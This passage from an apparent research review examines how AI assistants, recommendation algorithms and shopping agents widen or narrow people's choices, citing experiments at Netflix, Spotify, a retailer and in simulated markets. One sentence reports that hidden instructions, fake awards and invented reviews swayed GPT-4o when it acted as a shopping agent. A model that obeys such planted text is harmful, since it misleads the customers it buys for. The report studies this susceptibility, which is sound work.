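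These methods would help people who never change their prompts, but only developers can use them. Wright and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 and GPT-5 suggest that new models can produce considerably more varied output, though we can't tell from the study which changes were responsible.

The evidence is clearer for retrieval, in which a system consults documents before answering. In Wright and colleagues' study, retrieval added about 657 effective claims to an average of 940, a gain of 70%. The United States gained more than many other countries, probably because the documents came from a search run in the US. Wright and colleagues also warn that the gain could disappear if the web pages such systems retrieve fill up with AI-written text.

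### A second assistant, or a later start

If everyone's ideas converge on those of one assistant, adding a second might make them more varied again. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had 247 people write short essays without AI, with one assistant (Claude or ChatGPT), or with both assistants in specialized roles. For argumentative essays, for example, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

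| | Average similarity of ideas | Gain in essay quality (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two specialized assistants | 0.737 | 0.23 |

Ideas were significantly more alike with one assistant than with none, but variety was almost the same with two assistants as with none. However, the difference in variety between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065), and neither was the difference in quality. The two assistants used different models and had different roles, so either difference could explain the result. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants, and people found one assistant more helpful.

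Assistants can also ask questions and leave the ideas to the person. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), a system that did this broadened the range of ideas. A system that made suggestions narrowed people's ideas for using everyday objects but kept variety high when people invented products, perhaps because they first had to identify a real need.

Thinking before consulting an AI system should reduce anchoring for a similar reason. The best support comes from Dong and Yakura's AI refinement group, who wrote their metaphors first. Their metaphors stayed varied, but the non-native writers among them did not get the higher ratings that came with AI ideas. Starting alone may protect only the parts that people finish alone. In Kumar and colleagues' study, a single assistant commented on essays as people wrote them, and the writers' ideas still became more alike.

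## Do recommendation algorithms reduce the range of things people choose?

Shops and streaming services were recommending things to millions of people long before chatbots existed, so experiments on recommendation algorithms are often far larger than experiments on language models. The results of the recommendation experiments differ. At one online retailer, "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations led customers as a group to buy a narrower range of products. Personalized podcast recommendations narrowed the range each listener chose but made different listeners' choices less alike. At Netflix, two months of improvements to the algorithm in 2025 slightly widened the range of choices, both for individuals and for viewers as a group.

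### Why popular items gain

Online shops usually recommend products with a collaborative filter. It uses records of what people have viewed or bought, and no information about the products themselves. If many people who bought a certain tent also bought a certain stove, the filter shows that stove to the next person who looks at the tent.

Popular items have an advantage because they appear in more purchase records. Suppose 5,000 people have bought one stove, and five people have bought another that suits the tent better. There is plenty of data on who buys the first stove and almost none on who buys the second, so the filter recommends the first. More people then buy it, which adds to its data.

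Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, studied this feedback with a mathematical model and simulations. In a simple version of the model, people choose between two films. Each person follows the recommendation with probability *r* and otherwise picks the film they prefer, and the algorithm always recommends the film with more views so far. If a share *p* of people prefer the film that is in the lead, its share of viewing settles at

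p(1 − r) + r

With *r* at 0.3, a film that 40% of people prefer gets 58% of the viewing if it takes an early lead and 28% if it falls behind. Early luck can therefore decide which film becomes the hit, and the recommendations then keep it in the lead.

A recommendation algorithm can introduce each person to new things while concentrating people's choices overall. Suppose ten people each watch a different film, and then all watch an eleventh that an algorithm recommends. Each person has now watched two films instead of one, and the number of distinct films has risen from 10 to 11. But the eleventh film accounts for half of all viewing, and the effective number of films, calculated from entropy, has fallen from 10 to 6.3.

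This is why personal experience is a poor guide to the collective effect. In a blog post about the model, Slee (2009) notes that people often answer worries about recommenders by saying that Netflix has shown them all kinds of films they didn't know about. All ten people in the example could truthfully say something similar.

### A shop with and without recommendations

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity*, tested the prediction on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. For two weeks in August 2013, most of its 1.14 million visitors saw no recommendations. About 125,000 saw other products viewed by people who had viewed the same item, and about 137,000 saw other products bought by people who had bought the same item.

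Lee and Hosanagar measured collective diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everything sells equally well and close to 1 when a few things account for nearly all sales. They calculated it across product subcategories, such as speakers or desktop computers. Both kinds of recommendation raised the coefficient for both views and purchases, so collective diversity fell. Recommendations based on purchases had the larger effect, raising the share of purchases that went to the five best-selling subcategories from 10.0% to 14.5%.

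Recommendations did not clearly change the variety of items individuals bought. Each person's purchases were, if anything, spread slightly more evenly with recommendations than without, but the differences were tiny. Most buyers bought only one item, so there was little individual variety to measure.

The combinations that people bought are better evidence of exploration. Without recommendations, the five best-selling subcategories each shared buyers with an average of 36 other subcategories. With recommendations based on purchases, they shared buyers with an average of 52. People explored more of the shop, but those with similar histories explored the same parts of it. For example, people bought films from more genres, but the leading genre's share of film sales was 11 percentage points higher.

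Lee and Hosanagar found that the number of purchases rose in the least popular subcategories, but rose by more in the popular ones. The ten films in the example do slightly worse, because each still has one viewer but its share of viewing halves from 10% to 5%. A retailer might have no reason to drop a product that loses share but not sales, so collective diversity can fall without shrinking the range of products available.

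### Podcasts picked for each listener

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite pattern on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there saw a row of ten podcasts. Some saw the ten most popular among people of their age group, gender and country. The others saw ten that an algorithm picked, based mainly on the music they had listened to. Personalization increased podcast streaming by 29%.

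Holtz and colleagues then measured how people spread their listening across 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalized recommendations, so individual breadth fell. Collective diversity, measured by how far each person's mix of categories was from the group's average mix, rose by 6%.

The fall in individual breadth is the less certain of the two results. Personalization attracted many people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, so the listeners in the two groups were not fully comparable. Holtz and colleagues still estimated a fall of about the same size among people who would have streamed a podcast either way. But a podcast can have several category tags, so someone who streamed only one podcast could count as having varied taste. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall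 came from people streaming podcasts with fewer tags.

Personalization also affected what people streamed from parts of the app that the experiment did not change. When people streamed podcasts from search or their own libraries, entropy was 3.3% lower in the personalized group. This is modest evidence that recommendations change what people look for on their own.

### Why the two experiments disagree

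The most important difference is probably the baseline. Lee and Hosanagar's control group got no recommendations and found products independently, while the collaborative filter gave people with similar histories the same suggestions. Spotify's control group already saw the same popular podcasts as other people of their age, gender and country, so personalization replaced shared suggestions with more varied ones, much as AI ideas seem to have done in Ashkinaze and colleagues' brainstorming experiment. The Spotify result therefore doesn't show that personalized recommendations make people's choices more varied than having no recommendations would.

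The two experiments also measured different things. If every listener split their time evenly across all 13 podcast categories, the Gini coefficient would show no concentration, but Holtz and colleagues' measure would show no collective diversity because everyone would have the same mix.

The effect may also depend on the kind of product. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports simulations in which people make a growing share of their choices from recommendations, and the algorithms retrain on those choices. With data from the music service Last.fm, each person's range of choices widened sharply under every algorithm tested, most of all under a type of collaborative filter. With data from Amazon, the changes were mild, and under some algorithms the range narrowed slightly before recovering.

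### Better algorithms and moderately popular titles

Recommendation algorithms favour popular items partly because they have too little evidence about the others, so an algorithm that learns more from the same evidence should favour popular items less. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested this on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the algorithm Netflix was using at the start, while the other received every update released during the experiment. The researchers all worked for Netflix, though none of the updates aimed to promote less popular titles.

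The updates moved both recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles. The chance that two random plays were of the same title (Σ pᵢ²) fell by 1.2%, so the effective number of titles people watched as a group rose by about 1.2%. The number of different titles the average person played also rose by 1.2%, about twice the percentage increase in total plays, so people were not just watching more episodes of the same shows.

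Moderately popular titles gained the most, and the least popular half of the catalogue hardly changed. To see why, suppose that 50 out of 100 viewers would most enjoy a hit, 40 a moderately popular drama and 10 an obscure documentary. The algorithm recommends the hit unless it has good evidence that someone would prefer another title. If it can identify half of the drama's fans and none of the documentary's, it recommends the hit to 80 people. An update that identifies three-quarters of the drama's fans reduces this to 70. The documentary's fans still get the hit, because so few people have watched the documentary that there is little data for identifying who would like it.

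A gain of 1.2% is small, but it came from two months of routine work. It seems to have served viewers reasonably well. The number of titles they watched for at least half an hour (or to the end, if the title was shorter) rose by 1.3%, and the average title they played was about as good a match as before. However, a count of titles can't show whether people watched more kinds of thing, since ten crime dramas count as ten titles.

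In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) examined larger changes using a model fitted to the choices of two million Netflix users. They simulated what people would watch if Netflix replaced its algorithm with random recommendations, a list of the most popular titles, or matrix factorization, a form of collaborative filtering that was standard around 2015.

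| Replacement for the current algorithm | Change in engagement | Change in Σ pᵢ² | Change in effective number of titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | +2.6% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −30% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | −27% |

By these estimates, viewing is nearly as varied under the current algorithm as it would be under random recommendations, and far more varied than under the older methods. This helps reconcile the experiments, because Lee and Hosanagar tested an older kind of collaborative filter and Holtz and colleagues showed their control group a popularity list. Both methods tend to concentrate choices.

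The simulations used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization, so the comparison probably makes the current system look better than it should. The result also depends heavily on the measure. The Gini coefficient, which Lee and Hosanagar used, changed by about 1% or less in all three simulations, even where Σ pᵢ² rose by more than a third.

These findings may not apply to recommenders built on language models. The Netflix updates refined a system that learns from viewing records, whereas the language models in Malthouse and colleagues' tests drew on what they had learned from text and left out even some very large brands.

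### Would people have narrowed their choices anyway?

People like familiar things, so someone who watches only crime dramas on a streaming service might have done the same with a shelf of DVDs. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (Huang, Ji and Lin, 2025) provides good evidence of this preference from a two-week experiment on 2.1 million users of the Chinese app WeChat. An algorithm chose articles for one group. The other two groups saw articles that their contacts had shared, one with the contacts' endorsements displayed and one without. The researchers counted an article as novel if the person had not clicked on its topic in the previous month.

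Across the three groups, the odds that someone would click on a novel article were about half the odds for a familiar one. The algorithm showed people slightly fewer novel articles than their contacts did. But when people saw the algorithm's picks, the articles they clicked on were 2.8% more likely to be novel than when they saw contacts' articles without endorsements. The algorithm widened the range of articles people chose, probably because the novel articles it picked suited them better.

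This doesn't show that the algorithm widened people's reading compared with no recommendations, because contacts' articles are a kind of recommendation too. Lee and Hosanagar's experiment is better evidence on that point, because its control group saw no recommendations during the same two weeks. A natural drift towards familiar products would have affected all the groups equally, so it can't explain why the groups that saw recommendations collectively bought a narrower range. Drift is harder to rule out as an explanation for narrowing in each person's choices, because the experiment found no clear narrowing at that level.

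Another version of the objection is that recommenders only predict what people would have chosen anyway. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, using MovieLens, a non-commercial site that suggests films. For each of about 1,000 users, they took the 750 unwatched films the site predicted the person would like most and randomly divided them into three equal sets. The site could recommend films from the first set. Films from the second appeared only in a survey that asked users how good they expected each film to be, and films from the third were neither recommended nor included in the survey.

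Over six months, people watched about 3.0% of the films recommended to them, 1.4% of those that appeared only in a survey, and 1.2% of those that appeared in neither. The three sets matched each person's taste equally well, so the recommendations changed what people watched. Merely bringing a film to someone's attention had a much smaller effect. Recommendations also led people to look up more about a film, and made them less uncertain about films they had been unsure of. The experiment didn't measure how varied people's viewing was, so it doesn't establish whether viewing became more or less diverse, either for individuals or across the group.

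One study suggests that people may narrow their choices even without an algorithm. After watching a film, people were more certain how good similar films would be, and they were more likely to watch films they felt certain about. Someone who tries one heist film by chance could end up watching several.

Some of a recommender's apparent influence still comes from predicting what people would choose anyway. On Netflix, people who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than the average person would be without a recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that 51% of this gap would exist without the recommendations, because the algorithm picks people who are already more likely to watch.

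Comparing what people find for themselves with what they take from recommendations can be misleading. Holtz and colleagues describe an earlier study of Spotify in which self-directed listening was more varied than listening driven by algorithms. Users whose listening became more varied over time had also moved away from recommendations. But people who want something new may be more likely to search for it, while those who want background music may let the app choose. The wish for variety could then explain both the searching and the more varied listening.

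### When a platform adds variety

If an algorithm rarely shows something, low demand for it is weak evidence that people don't want it. Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, redesigned its suggestions to show a more balanced range of skin tones and tested the change in six countries. *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025) reports that engagement with previously underrepresented content rose by 15%, while overall activity stayed the same. People's choices also became more balanced across groups. So at least some of the earlier imbalance came from what Pinterest showed rather than from fixed preferences. But Pinterest decided what to balance, so the experiment didn't measure how much variety people would ask for if they controlled the suggestions.

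A brief change to recommendations can have effects that outlast it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to get users to sleep more. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities encouraged people to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

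Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. The campaign supplied the missing evidence, and the algorithm then recommended more of these videos. Much the same lack of evidence holds back niche products, but here the missing evidence was about an individual user's taste. The users gained a kind of video they evidently enjoyed, but their overall range may not have widened, because more celebrity videos could have crowded out other things. They also stayed up later, the opposite of what the campaign was meant to achieve.

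## What happens when an AI agent makes the shortlist or the choice?

A recommendation algorithm leaves the decision to the person, but an AI agent can cut thousands of options to two or make the purchase itself. In an experiment on films, books and podcasts, an agent that knew nothing about its user chose a more varied but far more mainstream set than people chose for themselves. An agent with a profile of the user chose less popular titles and, by one of two measures, a slightly narrower range. In simulated markets, shopping agents contacted few sellers, tended to take the first offer, and made worse purchases when they had more sellers to choose from.

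### A coin toss and a real choice

Matz and colleagues compared agents' choices with two baselines. For each of 1,000 US Facebook users, their first study arranged 100 pages the user already followed into 50 random pairs. GPT-4o then picked the page in each pair that the user should follow next. A generic agent saw only the names of the two pages. A personalized agent also had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line profile GPT-4o had written from their status updates.

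The baseline in the first study was a coin toss between the two pages in each pair. Nobody in the study chose between the pages, although a summary from Columbia Business School describes the baseline as people's unaided choices. The coin toss represents a person's existing mix of tastes without any selection, and almost any consistent way of selecting would shift that mix. If users had been asked to keep half their pages, they might also have kept the famous bands and dropped the local ones. The study can therefore show that agents favour some of a person's interests over others, but not that they do so more than the person would.

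The second study has a much better baseline, since 348 people chose from the same catalogues as the agents. GPT-5-mini picked the same number of titles as each person had chosen. The personalized agent used a 20-line profile that GPT-5.2 had written from the person's ChatGPT history. The table gives the standardized difference (*d*) between each agent's choices and the baseline.

| | Generic, against coin toss | Personalized, against coin toss | Generic, against people's choices | Personalized, against people's choices |
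|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread across categories | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | −0.02 |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Every difference except −0.02 is statistically significant. The studies measure psychological diversity differently. For Facebook pages, it is how much the pages' followers differ in personality, so a mix of pages that attract extraverts and pages that attract introverts scores high. For films, books and podcasts, it is the average distance between embeddings of the titles' descriptions, which is closer to measuring subject matter.

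The generic agent favoured popular things slightly on Facebook and very strongly in the catalogues, probably because on Facebook it could only choose among things the person already liked. In the catalogues it could ignore the person's taste and pick well-known titles from every genre, which would explain why its choices were both more mainstream and more varied.

That variety didn't necessarily make people differ from one another. The generic agent had the same catalogue and no information about the user, so its lists for two people could differ only by chance or because one person had picked more titles. Matz and colleagues didn't report collective diversity, but it was presumably very low. Each user would get a wider range of films than they would have picked, but much the same range as everyone else, like the four people who received one list.

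The personalized agent, by contrast, picked less popular titles than people picked for themselves, perhaps because a profile lists details such as a hobby or a job but not the ordinary wish to see a hit. The study didn't measure how much people would have enjoyed the agent's picks, so the less popular titles could have been either good finds or mistakes.

Ranking the options had much less effect than delegating the choice. Some participants saw the catalogue in random order, some in an order GPT-5.2 generated to appeal to a general audience, and some in an order it tailored to them. The order did not significantly affect how varied their choices were, and only slightly affected how distinctive those choices were. But participants could see all 150 titles and chose at least ten, so they had reason to look beyond the first row.

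### Why a good guess can narrow a person's range

An agent with a perfect model of someone's taste can still narrow the range of what they watch. Suppose a person watches comedies half the time, dramas 30% of the time and documentaries 20% of the time. An agent designed to predict each evening's genre as accurately as possible will always pick a comedy and be right half the time. An agent that picked genres in the same proportions as the person would be right only 38% of the time. The more accurate agent cuts the effective number of genres from 2.8 to 1.

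Choosing one title at a time makes this worse. Matz and colleagues repeated the second study with agents that picked a single title, removed it from the catalogue and then picked another. They also gave some agents the titles the person had chosen, with or without the profile, and asked for new ones. The table again shows differences from people's own choices.

| What the agent knew | Spread across genres, all at once | Spread across genres, one at a time | Distinctiveness, all at once | Distinctiveness, one at a time |
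|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.29 | −0.80 | −2.20 | −2.44 |
| Profile from ChatGPT history | −0.02 | −0.16 | +0.74 | +0.57 |
| Titles the person had chosen | −0.04 | −1.58 | −0.20 | +0.49 |
| Both | −0.02 | −0.83 | +0.69 | +0.71 |

The generic agent's advantage in variety disappeared when it chose one title at a time. An agent that picks twelve films together can balance them, but the generic agent's one-at-a-time prompt didn't include its earlier picks. The agents that knew people's past choices did receive their own earlier picks, but as further evidence of the person's taste. If such an agent picked a thriller, its next prompt described someone who liked thrillers slightly more.

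These results may be a better guide to everyday use than the main ones, because someone who asks an agent for a film every Friday is choosing one at a time. Matz and colleagues conclude that choosing one at a time and using data about past choices in the same domain both increase the loss of diversity and distinctiveness. Their figures support this for diversity, at least when agents choose one at a time. For distinctiveness, the results are mixed because the agent that knew only the person's past choices picked less popular titles when it chose one at a time.

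With most of the personalized agents, participants with unusual or varied taste were also no more likely than others to get unusual or varied picks. The +0.74 in the table is therefore an average shift towards less popular titles, and a fan of blockbusters may have received as many obscure films as a fan of obscure ones. Agents given a person's past choices tracked differences in taste much better, especially when they made all their picks at once.

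### More sellers, worse purchases

A shopping agent can compare far more sellers than a person has time for, which ought to widen the consideration set. *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's simulated market, tested this with agents that shopped for customers and other agents that sold for businesses. A typical customer wanted a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and amenities, such as live music. The customer's agent searched, questioned restaurants' agents and accepted an offer. The benefit to the customer was

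benefit = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and value is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a suitable purchase at that price gains the customer $20 and an unsuitable one loses $20.

Researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 in a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants. The total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but contacting more restaurants was not associated with better purchases.

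One reason may be that agents rarely waited to compare offers. In a separate test, most models accepted the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time. The researchers suggest that a long list leads agents to contact more unsuitable restaurants, whose offers may then arrive first. They think the problem may come partly from how they built the market. If so, making agents wait for several offers might remove much of it.

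GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible benefit when the market gave them a shortlist of the three restaurants that best matched the request. Even with ordinary search, the stronger models did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. The market had no human shoppers, so we can't tell whether people would have contacted more restaurants or made better purchases.

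### What sways a shopping agent

Sellers can also influence which option an agent picks. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models compare pairs of similar products from an online shop and put the better one in the cart. In some of the 80,000 trials, the researchers added a line under one product, such as a claim that it was a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. Thirty people made the same kind of choice. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being picked.

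| | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| o4-mini | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 |

Cherep and colleagues say that agents were more susceptible than people on every dimension, but their figures don't support this for the added lines, since nine of the 17 models responded to them less than people did. The human figures are also imprecise because they come from only 30 people. Most models did rely heavily on ratings, and when two products had the same rating, most turned to price. When the products matched on both rating and price, the added line raised GPT-5's chance of picking a product by 53.3 percentage points.

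Picking the better-rated product is reasonable when a customer has stated no preferences, but agents seemed to decide based on one feature at a time. When the prompt said the user valued expert recommendations, agents followed the expert's pick almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings, and when it said the user distrusted experts, the recommendation had almost no effect. Someone who mentions a tight budget to such an agent may never hear about a much better product that costs a little more.

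If many customers' agents choose by the same feature, they will buy the same product. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of this research, cites early evidence that AI agents concentrate demand on a few products. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports that in a simulated freight market with 50 shippers and 20 carriers, three separately trained models, each playing the shippers, favoured the same carrier on the first day. Even unreliable carriers always delivered in this simulation, so agents lost nothing by ignoring reviews. Real shippers would have more reason to look further.

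Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and their successors' behavior is hard to predict. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions, all of which worked on GPT-4o. But both models took the first offer every time in some tests. The review also cites research in which updating a model substantially changed products' market shares, so a seller that does well with one version could lose many customers with the next.

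### A two-item list with the best product on it

An agent that only makes a shortlist leaves the final choice to the person, but the shortlist can still change that choice. In Guo and colleagues' model, the attribute that stands out, and so gets too much weight, is the one that differs more, in proportion, between two products. When that attribute is price, a product seems to be worth

δ × (value of its quality to the shopper) − price

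where δ is a number below 1 that shrinks the value of quality.

Suppose δ is 0.6, and products A, B and C have qualities of 3, 2.2 and 2. The amount shoppers would pay per unit of quality is spread evenly between $0 and $100. A shopper who would pay $45 per unit values A at $135, B at $99 and C at $90. Without AI, the shop shows only A and C. The AI assistant can find all three and shows each shopper the two worth the most to them after subtracting the price. The model's formulas give the following prices, which can be very low because the products cost nothing to make.

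| | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Shopper buys | True value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $36.00 | Not shown | $12.00 | A | $99.00 |
| AI makes a shortlist | $25.56 | $3.12 | $1.42 | B | $95.88 |
| AI makes the choice | $42.60 | $5.21 | $2.37 | B | $93.79 |

Without AI, price stands out because A costs three times as much as C but is only one and a half times as good. The shopper therefore discounts A's value from $135 to $81, then subtracts its $36 price to get $45. The same calculation for C gives $42, so the shopper buys A.

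With the assistant, A is cheaper and still the best buy, with a true value of $109.44 after subtracting the price. B is second at $95.88, so the shortlist is A and B. But A now costs eight times as much as B. To the shopper, A seems to be worth $55.44 and B $56.28, so they buy B. Compared with their original purchase, they give up $36 worth of quality to save $32.88.

The shopper would have made a better purchase from a worse shortlist. If the assistant had shown C instead of B, at the same prices, C would have seemed worth $52.58 and the shopper would have bought A. An assistant could do this deliberately, but it would be steering people by showing them a poor alternative, and sellers would probably change their prices in response.

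About 6% of shoppers in this example lose out in the same way, but shoppers as a whole gain from the assistant because competition from B lowers the other prices.

Letting the AI choose removes the shopper's error but doesn't help this shopper. Sellers know that the agent gives quality its full weight, so they charge more. At the new prices B is the best buy and the agent correctly picks it, but the shopper ends up worse off than in either of the other cases. This result is theoretical and assumes that the AI knows exactly what each shopper will pay for quality. Still, it shows that checking whether an assistant ranks products correctly isn't enough to establish that people buy well with its help.

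### How long should the list be?

The best length for a list depends on how much the person has told the assistant. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model a shopper who describes what they want, receives *n* suggestions and picks the best. The shopper and the assistant together try to maximize

E[match of the best suggestion] − λₛ ln n − λ_c I

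where *I* is the amount of information in the description, λ_c is the cost of providing it, and λₛ is the cost of searching the list.

A longer list makes up for preferences the shopper hasn't stated. If someone buying headphones hasn't mentioned price, style or size, and each has three options, the assistant needs 27 suggestions to cover every combination. If the shopper states a price, nine are enough. The best length grows exponentially with the number of features the shopper hasn't specified. The best list also gets longer when preferences are harder to describe, but when products are harder to compare, it gets shorter and the shopper should say more.

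For a product with 15 relevant features, Dong and colleagues give 15 suggestions as a plausible best length for the list, although the growth rate they quote would give about nine. These figures are for an assistant that draws suggestions at random from its beliefs about what the shopper wants. A more sophisticated assistant can keep its suggestions closer to the shopper's description. With many features, the best approach is then to rely entirely on either description or search, whichever takes less effort. If describing preferences takes little effort, the best list has a single item, which is nearly the same as delegating the choice.

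The model assumes that shoppers always recognize the best item on the list, whereas in Guo and colleagues' model they can miss it. It also assumes that going from 10 items to 20 takes no more work than going from 5 to 10. Long lists would be less attractive if each extra item took the same effort, as in Hauser and Wernerfelt's account of consideration sets. Guo and colleagues cite a field experiment in which longer recommendation lists could reduce purchases, partly because they discouraged people from starting to look.

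## When does AI advice help experts by cutting down their alternatives?

Cutting down someone's alternatives seems to work best when the AI is better than the person at judging them but still leaves the person some choice. In a wildfire game, players who could choose only among actions that an AI system rated highly did better than unaided players, and slightly better than the AI alone. The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Doctors treating complex cases of sepsis did better with one recommended treatment than with a list of treatments to avoid, but not clearly better than with no AI. An AI system helped doctors diagnose very difficult cases by making their lists of possible diagnoses longer.

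### Can people have too many options?

A common argument for short lists is choice overload, the idea that too many options make people less satisfied with what they choose, or less likely to choose at all. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) describes the best-known experiment, in which Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of them bought a jam, compared with 30% of those who saw the smaller one. In another experiment, people who picked from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with their choice than people who picked from 6.

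Later experiments often failed to find the effect. Scheibehenne repeated the jam experiment in a German supermarket and found no overload, and Greifeneder found none with chocolates. When Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants, the average effect of having more options was virtually zero. But some experiments found strong overload, and in others people were happier or more likely to choose when they had more options.

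Overload seems to happen only when people don't already know what they want and no option is obviously the best, and even then it doesn't happen reliably. People with clear preferences tend to be more satisfied when they choose from a larger selection.

AI may be able to help experts by removing options that would be mistakes. This is a better reason to shorten their lists than overload, since experts usually know their options well. The experiments on overload also mostly measured satisfaction or whether people chose anything, and a doctor can be satisfied with the wrong treatment.

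### Restricting choices in a wildfire game

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. At each step of a task, their AI system gives every possible action a score, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The person must then choose from an action set, which contains the AI's favourite and every other action for which

score + W ≥ top score − ε

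ε (epsilon), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far below the favourite an action can score and still remain. W is a small random boost that averaged about 0.008 in the experiment.

Suppose someone fighting a fire could put out any of five burning areas, which the AI scores at 1, 0.96, 0.91, 0.6 and 0. Ignoring the boost, an ε of 0 leaves only the highest-scoring area, 0.05 leaves two, 0.1 leaves three and 1 leaves all five. For a given ε, the person has more choice when several actions score close to the highest.

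The random boost makes it easier to find the best ε. Without it, a tiny change in ε could suddenly add an action to the set or remove one, but the boost makes people's average results change smoothly with ε, so results at 0.10 are a good guide to results at 0.11. Straitouri and colleagues' search method uses this smoothness by testing the middle of each range of values, dropping the ranges where people do clearly worse, halving the rest and repeating.

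In the game, a fire spreads through a forest of 100 tiles. Each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may then spread from the others to adjacent healthy tiles, especially where the trees are dense. The AI was a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games. Straitouri and colleagues recruited 1,600 people online, and each played ten games with various values of ε.

With the best ε, about 0.1, players lost 29.65% fewer tiles to fire than unaided players and 2.31% fewer than the AI alone. By these figures, the AI alone lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided players, so most of the improvement came from the AI, and the players' own choices added a little more.

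That small addition is the reason to leave people some choice. If ε is 0, the player carries out the AI's decisions and can't do better than it. The AI's scores are only estimates, so when two tiles score 1 and 0.96, the second may well be the better choice. Players seem to have chosen well among such close alternatives, even though the AI could see the same map. In real work, people may also know things the AI doesn't. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has talked to the patient.

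### When the best action is missing

Players could see the burning tiles that the AI had removed, but they couldn't select them. If the AI gave the best tile a low score, the player couldn't correct the mistake, even an obvious one. The average results include any such mistakes, but Straitouri and colleagues did not separately test how much harm those mistakes did.

A shorter list helps an expert when the improvement in choosing outweighs the risk that the best option is missing. Suppose a doctor picks the best of 15 treatments half the time, but would pick it 60% of the time from a list of four that included it. If the AI's list includes the best treatment in 95% of cases, the doctor picks it 57% of the time. If the list includes it in only 80% of cases, the doctor picks it 48% of the time, which is worse than without the AI. The loss would be larger if the AI tended to leave out the best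 treatment in unusual cases that the doctor would have recognized. If many hospitals used the same system, they would all lose that treatment at once.

The wildfire result may not apply to experts, because the players were members of the public and the AI was much better at the game than they were. An expert who is better than the AI at some kinds of cases has more to lose from having their options restricted.

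The system used the same value of ε in every situation, and Straitouri and colleagues suggest that a separate value for each situation might work better. A hospital could also let doctors override the restriction, which would turn it back into advice. Doctors might have good reason to want this even if the restriction improved their average results, because they may value the freedom to decide.

### Sets that usually contain the right answer

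Conformal prediction gives a doctor a list of diagnoses, called a prediction set, that should include the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. To construct these sets, developers run an AI model on past cases with known answers and record the probability it gave the right answer each time. They then find a cut-off that the right answer met in 95% of those cases. A new patient's set contains every diagnosis whose probability meets the cut-off. The method works if new patients resemble past ones.

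In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that this guarantee is less useful to a doctor than it sounds, because the 95% is an average over all patients and may not hold for a particular kind of patient. Suppose that 90% of patients have common conditions, and their sets include the right diagnosis 97% of the time. The sets for the other 10% could then include it only 77% of the time, and the overall average would still be 95%.

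A prediction set also doesn't show which of its diagnoses are more likely. Hullman and colleagues imagine three possibilities, A, B and C, which normally have probabilities of one-half, one-third and one-sixth, and an AI whose set contains only B and C. One doctor might consider B and C equally likely. Another might reason that B is normally twice as likely as C and give B 63%, C 32% and A the remaining 5%, in case the set is wrong. A cautious doctor might ignore the probabilities and choose the treatment with the least harmful worst outcome. They conclude that there is no single best way to use a prediction set unless the doctor's aim is to avoid the worst outcomes.

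The guarantee also doesn't account for information that the doctor has but the model lacks. For example, a diagnosis that seems unlikely from a photograph of a rash may be likely once the patient mentions a recent trip.

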